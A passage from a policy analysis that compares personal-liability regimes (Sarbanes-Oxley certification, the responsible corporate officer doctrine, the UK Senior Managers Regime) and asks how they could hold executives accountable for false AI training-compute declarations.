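Personal penalties may deter employees whom a fine on the firm would not, but nobody has measured how much misreporting they prevent. The main models differ in what an authority must prove. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's accounts and can go to prison for up to 20 years if they know the certificate is false. Another US doctrine lets prosecutors convict a manager who could have prevented an offence, even if she knew nothing about it. UK financial regulators can penalise a named manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Authorities have used all these powers sparingly, and the UK is now cutting back part of its regime.

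### Certifying the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders denied knowing about the false accounting. The act requires two certificates from the chief executive and the chief financial officer. In one, they state that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, according to Counsel Stack's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*. They also vouch for the controls meant to bring important information to their attention.

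The other certificate is required by criminal law. Justia's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021) reproduces the rule that it must accompany every periodic report containing financial statements. An officer who signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet the legal requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million if the officer does so wilfully, although it is hard to see how someone could knowingly sign a false certificate without also doing so wilfully.

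A chief executive who signed a false training declaration would be fairly safe from liability if her engineers had hidden the fine-tuning from her, as she would be under Rule 10b-5. The statement about controls would reduce that protection, because she could not honestly vouch for a system in which nobody adds up the compute used by different teams.

The first major prosecution for false certification failed. HealthSouth, a hospital company, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and in 2003 prosecutors charged its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with false certification and other crimes. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified against him, but the jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. Prosecutors have seldom used the offence since, probably because securities fraud carries the same 20-year maximum and doesn't require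 a signed certificate.

Another part of the act lets the SEC take money from executives without proving that they did anything wrong. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and finance chief repay a year's bonuses and their profits from selling the company's shares. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, though the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. Since 2023 listed companies have also had to recover excess performance pay from executives after an accounting correction, whoever caused it. An AI law could make a chief executive repay any bonus that depended on an illegally trained model.

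### Convicting managers who didn't know

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped mislabelled drugs, although the jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court confirmed that an officer can be guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, according to Kelley Drye's *Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*. Prosecutors don't have to prove knowledge, intent, negligence or participation, as Cooley's *The RCO Doctrine on the Rise* explains. The officer's main defence is that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

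John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, and colleagues assured him that the local manager was dealing with them. A later inspection found more contamination. Acme pleaded guilty. Park testified that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company", and according to Food Quality & Safety, that was enough to convict him. He paid a fine of $250. His conviction was less harsh than the rule behind it, because he had been warned and had reason to doubt his staff.

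Later penalties were heavier. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company behind a salmonella outbreak, each received three months in prison for something their company did without their knowledge, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. But the appeals court majority that upheld the sentences in 2016 relied partly on a finding that the two men should have known about the problem.

In *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, an article for the Food and Drug Law Institute, Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues (2018) found that prosecutors have mostly limited cases under this doctrine to people who allegedly knew about or took part in the misconduct. In one exception, executives of Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty although prosecutors offered no evidence that they had known about the company's violations. The executives paid a total of $34.5 million,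 and the government excluded them from federal health programmes.

According to Venable (2017), the government has argued that the doctrine gives executives a "robust incentive" to look for wrongdoing in their companies. Signers of training declarations need that incentive too. But it is weaker in practice than in law if prosecutors rarely charge anyone who didn't know about the wrongdoing. It has probably weakened further since May 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order discouraging criminal enforcement of regulatory offences that require no guilty state of mind. The order doesn't overturn *Park*, and a later president could revoke the order.

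### Naming a person for each function

The UK's Senior Managers Regime was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had found an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility" that protected senior bankers from enforcement, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality*. Since 2016, banks have had to record which senior manager is responsible for each important area. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the responsible manager, but it must prove that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

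Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB Bank, oversaw its relationship with the supplier that moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The move went badly wrong. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly. He had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance from the supplier, according to City A.M.'s *TSB Bank's ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle*. The bank's fine was £48.65 million, almost 600 times as much. A manager who rents chips for an AI developer could make a similar mistake by accepting a cloud company's summary without asking for the logs.

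A case against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, is closer to a false declaration. In 2019 he approved a letter in which the bank told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that he was not close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had stopped communicating with him well before joining Barclays, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). Emails showed that Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" friends and had been in contact with him days before the bank announced his appointment.

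The tribunal found that the statements were inaccurate, that Staley knew this, and that he had unreasonably risked misleading the FCA (Mishcon de Reya). It upheld his ban from senior roles in finance and fined him £1.1 million. The tribunal wrote that the FCA "must be able to rely upon" what firms tell it (Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025)). The official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) describes his fault as failing to correct his employer's letter, so an executive can be punished for a false declaration that someone else wrote.

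UK regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter, and the following year he approved the misleading letter about Epstein. The personal fine did not stop him, though one man's conduct proves little about deterrence in general.

The FCA rarely punishes senior managers. It had opened 34 investigations involving them by September 2020, according to its freedom of information response (FCA, 2020). By 2023 the count was 64, with one enforcement action (IFA Magazine, *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*). More may follow, since six of the FCA's 23 most recently opened cases concern only individuals, according to Latham & Watkins. *FCA Eyes Higher Fines After Setbacks In Staley Case* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the FCA also plans to raise fines on individuals after tribunals cut several of its sanctions.

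Meanwhile, the UK is reducing the paperwork. According to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), the regulators proposed in October 2026 to abolish the Certification Regime, which requires firms to confirm every year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. Firms could also fill some senior roles by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Senior managers would keep their duty to take reasonable steps. The changes depend on a bill that was before the House of Commons in late November (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)).

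Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that certification covers about 139,000 people and that ending it would save firms an estimated £133 million a year. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) records that some firms told the government the certificate had become a formality. Firms have a financial interest in ending certification, but the complaint is plausible, and an AI authority should avoid making every engineer sign.

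The table applies each model to a chief executive who signs a declaration that leaves out the fine-tuning.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley certificate | Responsible-officer doctrine | UK Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority must prove | She knew it was false | She had the power to prevent the violation | She failed to take reasonable steps |
| Main sanction | Up to 10 or 20 years in prison | Usually up to a year in prison | Fine and ban |
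| Her staff deceived her despite good checks | Not liable | Liable unless powerless | Not liable |
| She never asked about fine-tuning | Liable only if she deliberately avoided the truth | Liable | Probably liable |

### What the research can show

Executives whom US authorities catch misreporting company finances usually lose their jobs. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed all 2,206 people identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of enforcement, 93% had lost their jobs, and most had been explicitly fired. Criminal charges and penalties followed for 28%, with prison sentences averaging 4.3 years. Like the same researchers' study of firms, this one covers only those the authorities caught, so it can't measure deterrence. Some would have lost their jobs anyway because their companies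 were failing.

The head of training in the earlier example has a 10% chance of discovery and still expects a net gain of $1 million from lying. If 28% of those discovered went to prison, her chance of prison would be 2.8%, and the threat would deter her if she would give up more than about $36 million to avoid the sentence. If only 5% went to prison, she would have to be willing to give up more than $200 million. A 20-year maximum, such as the one in the proposed superintelligence ban, adds little deterrence if prosecutors almost never win a case.

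Company accounts from before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offer some support for certification. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that US companies had increasingly used accounting estimates to flatter their profits until the act, and that the practice became much less common afterwards. But companies more often changed their actual business to hit profit targets, for instance by cutting research spending, which the certificate doesn't forbid. A developer might similarly shift work into a category that the declaration doesn't count. The study can't isolate the effect of the signature, because the same act created a new regulator for auditors and tightened internal controls, and Enron's collapse had made companies more careful.

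In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of almost 950 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found that share prices barely moved in response, while Beverly Hirtle found that bank shares rose when the banks' leaders signed. Both studies measure how investors responded to the signatures, not whether signing made executives more honest.

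Experiments with invented scenarios come closer to the actual decision. In a 1996 study, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson asked business students and executives how likely they would be to act like a manager who fixes prices, pays bribes, breaks emissions rules or manipulates sales figures. Those who thought the act seriously wrong were unlikely to do it whatever the consequences. The others were more reluctant if they expected legal or social penalties. The researchers randomly varied details of the scenarios to test their effects, but participants estimated the risk of punishment themselves, and people who dislike an offence may also think it riskier. A stated intention also doesn't show what someone would do with a bonus at stake.

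Reviews of the UK regime rely largely on opinion. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but they were answering their own supervisor. Rundle (2021), in *The SMCR, five years on*, thinks clearer responsibilities have been a "sobering incentive" for many managers. Responding to a similar argument, the consultancy Bovill said the small number of cases doesn't show deterrence, because many investigations close without action (Financial Reporter's *FCA secures just one enforcement action under SMCR*). The regime began covering banks in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other firms in 2019, so researchers could test deterrence better by comparing misconduct at firms already covered with misconduct at firms not yet covered.

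Signing alone may not make declarations much more honest. A well-known 2012 paper claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. A larger study in 2020 did not find the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found that data in one of its experiments had been fabricated.

### Scapegoats and refusals

Critics worry that companies will blame a junior employee to protect the people in charge. The Volkswagen and Boeing prosecutions give some support to this worry, since most of the people charged in the United States were engineers or managers below the top level. A declaration law can reduce the risk by specifying by role who must sign and including the chief executive. It should also penalize the firm, so that blaming an employee doesn't reduce the firm's own penalty. US law already lets prosecutors charge both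 the company and the employee for the same crime (Doyle, *Corporate Criminal Liability*, 2013).

An executive's signature is not always enough to convict them. HealthSouth's chief executive had signed, but the jury acquitted him after hearing from subordinates who had admitted the fraud and hoped for lighter sentences. An authority would need evidence that doesn't depend on witnesses like these, such as a record of who had opened the training budget and when.

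Competent people might also refuse to sign. If an honest head of training has a 1% chance of wrongly receiving a $5 million fine, signing costs her $50,000 on average, which a frontier developer could easily add to her pay. Extra pay compensates less well for the risk of prison, so prison should require proof that the signer lied or knew of a serious risk that the figure was false. Some refusals would be useful. If a manager won't sign because the logs are unreliable, her refusal can warn the authority, provided that the developer has to report it with her reason and can't punish her for refusing.

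Cautious signers may report too much instead. Laura Bridgewater, a lawyer quoted by Global Relay, says the FCA's message is that individuals should report anything potentially relevant and let the regulator assess it. Banks follow much the same principle when they send US authorities millions of suspicious activity reports a year, and officials can't study them all. An AI authority would oversee only a handful of developers, so it could cope with extra notices, but inflated figures would do more harm. A signer who expects 8 × 10^25 operations might declare 9.9 × 10^25 to be safe, and an authority that added up such figures would overestimate how fast training was growing. To avoid this, the form could ask separately for a best estimate and an upper limit.

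### Who pays the manager's fine?

A fine on a manager deters her no more than a fine on the firm if the firm pays it for her. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets a company cover many of a manager's fines and settlements if she acted in good faith, and pay her legal costs while a case continues. Insurance can cover more than the company can. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a final court ruling establishes it, so a manager who settles without admitting anything may pay nothing herself.

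The law can forbid companies from covering their employees' fines. FCA rules stop firms from paying a fine that the regulator imposes on an employee, and from insuring against it. The US rule on recovering executives' performance pay also bans companies from compensating them for the pay they lose. A declaration law could copy these bans but still let the company pay for a lawyer, because an innocent engineer who couldn't afford one might have to settle. The company could raise an engineer's salary in advance to make up for the risk of a fine, but the fine would still deter her from lying, because she would receive the higher salary whether or not she lied and would pay the fine only if the authority caught her.

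### The right to silence

Under US law, employees have a privilege against self-incrimination but companies do not. This matters most after a false or incomplete declaration. Suppose the head of training discovers that a run has passed 10^26 operations, and the law requires her to report it personally. Her report would be evidence of her own offence, so she could argue that the Fifth Amendment allows her to stay silent.

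The Supreme Court has treated reporting duties differently depending on who must report. In 1927 it held that someone with illegal income must still file a tax return, though he may object to particular questions. In 1968 it overturned the conviction of a gambler who had not registered with the tax authorities, because registering would have exposed him to prosecution. A routine declaration before a lawful training run looks more like the tax return, while a duty to report an overrun looks more like the gambler's registration.

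Congress could avoid the problem by placing the duty to correct on the company and barring prosecutors from using the correction against the person who files it. Prosecutors could get the compute logs either way. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that an employee who keeps company records must hand them over even if they incriminate him, although prosecutors may not tell the jury that he produced them. The privilege against self-incrimination also protects only a refusal to answer, so a signer who gives a false answer can't rely on it later.

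Personal penalties may still make investigations harder. An engineer might explain a strange log entry if only her employer were at risk, but ask for a lawyer if she could be fined too. In the EU she could also refuse to answer, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that individuals don't have to give answers that could expose them to punitive fines. An authority could promise immunity to staff who didn't sign the declaration and who tell the truth, since their evidence would usually be more useful to it than fining them.

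### Three signatures on one declaration

A compute manager, a head of training and a chief executive might all sign a training declaration. If all three sign the same statement, each can claim to have relied on the others. It would be better for each to certify the part they can check.

| Signer | What the signer can know | What the signer should certify | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute manager | Chips, sites, bookings and logs | The hardware list and logs are complete | Criminal for knowing or reckless falsehood or for tampering |
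| Head of training | Every planned stage, including fine-tuning | The total includes all stages | The same, and a civil fine for not making reasonable enquiries |
| Chief executive | Budget, launch plans and the purpose of the run | The company has working checks and no undeclared projects | Criminal for knowing or reckless falsehood, a civil fine for not taking reasonable steps, and loss of bonuses tied to the model |

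The authority can also compare separate statements. In the running example, the head of training declares 117 days of training on 20,000 chips, or 8 × 10^25 operations. The compute manager, who may know nothing about the fine-tuning, truthfully reports that the same team has booked the chips for 161 days. At the same speed, 161 days of training would take 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The authority can ask what the other 44 days are for before it grants the exemption.

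To hide the fine-tuning, the head of training would need the compute manager to falsify the booking or disguise its purpose. If each of the three signers had a 30% chance of refusing to lie, and they decided independently, at least one would refuse about 66% of the time. Their decisions would not be fully independent, because the chief executive controls the pay and promotion of the other two. The compute manager should therefore be able to send the logs directly to the authority.

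In the earlier example, a developer's pre-training and fine-tuning teams never compared their figures. Under a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, nobody would be punished, because nobody knew the total was wrong. Under the responsible-officer doctrine, the chief executive could be convicted over a form she had no reason to doubt. A duty to take reasonable steps fits better. The head of training should have asked both teams for their plans, and the chief executive should have made sure that someone was responsible for the total. If they did these things and a team still gave them a false figure, they should owe nothing except any bonus that depended on the illegal model.

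The chief executive deserves a harsher sanction if she ordered the omission. A founder worth billions might regard even a $100 million fine as a cost of finishing first. A ban from running any AI developer, like Staley's ban from senior roles in finance, would take away something she probably values more. The ban would also have to cover advisory roles and control through shares, or she could keep directing the company without signing anything.
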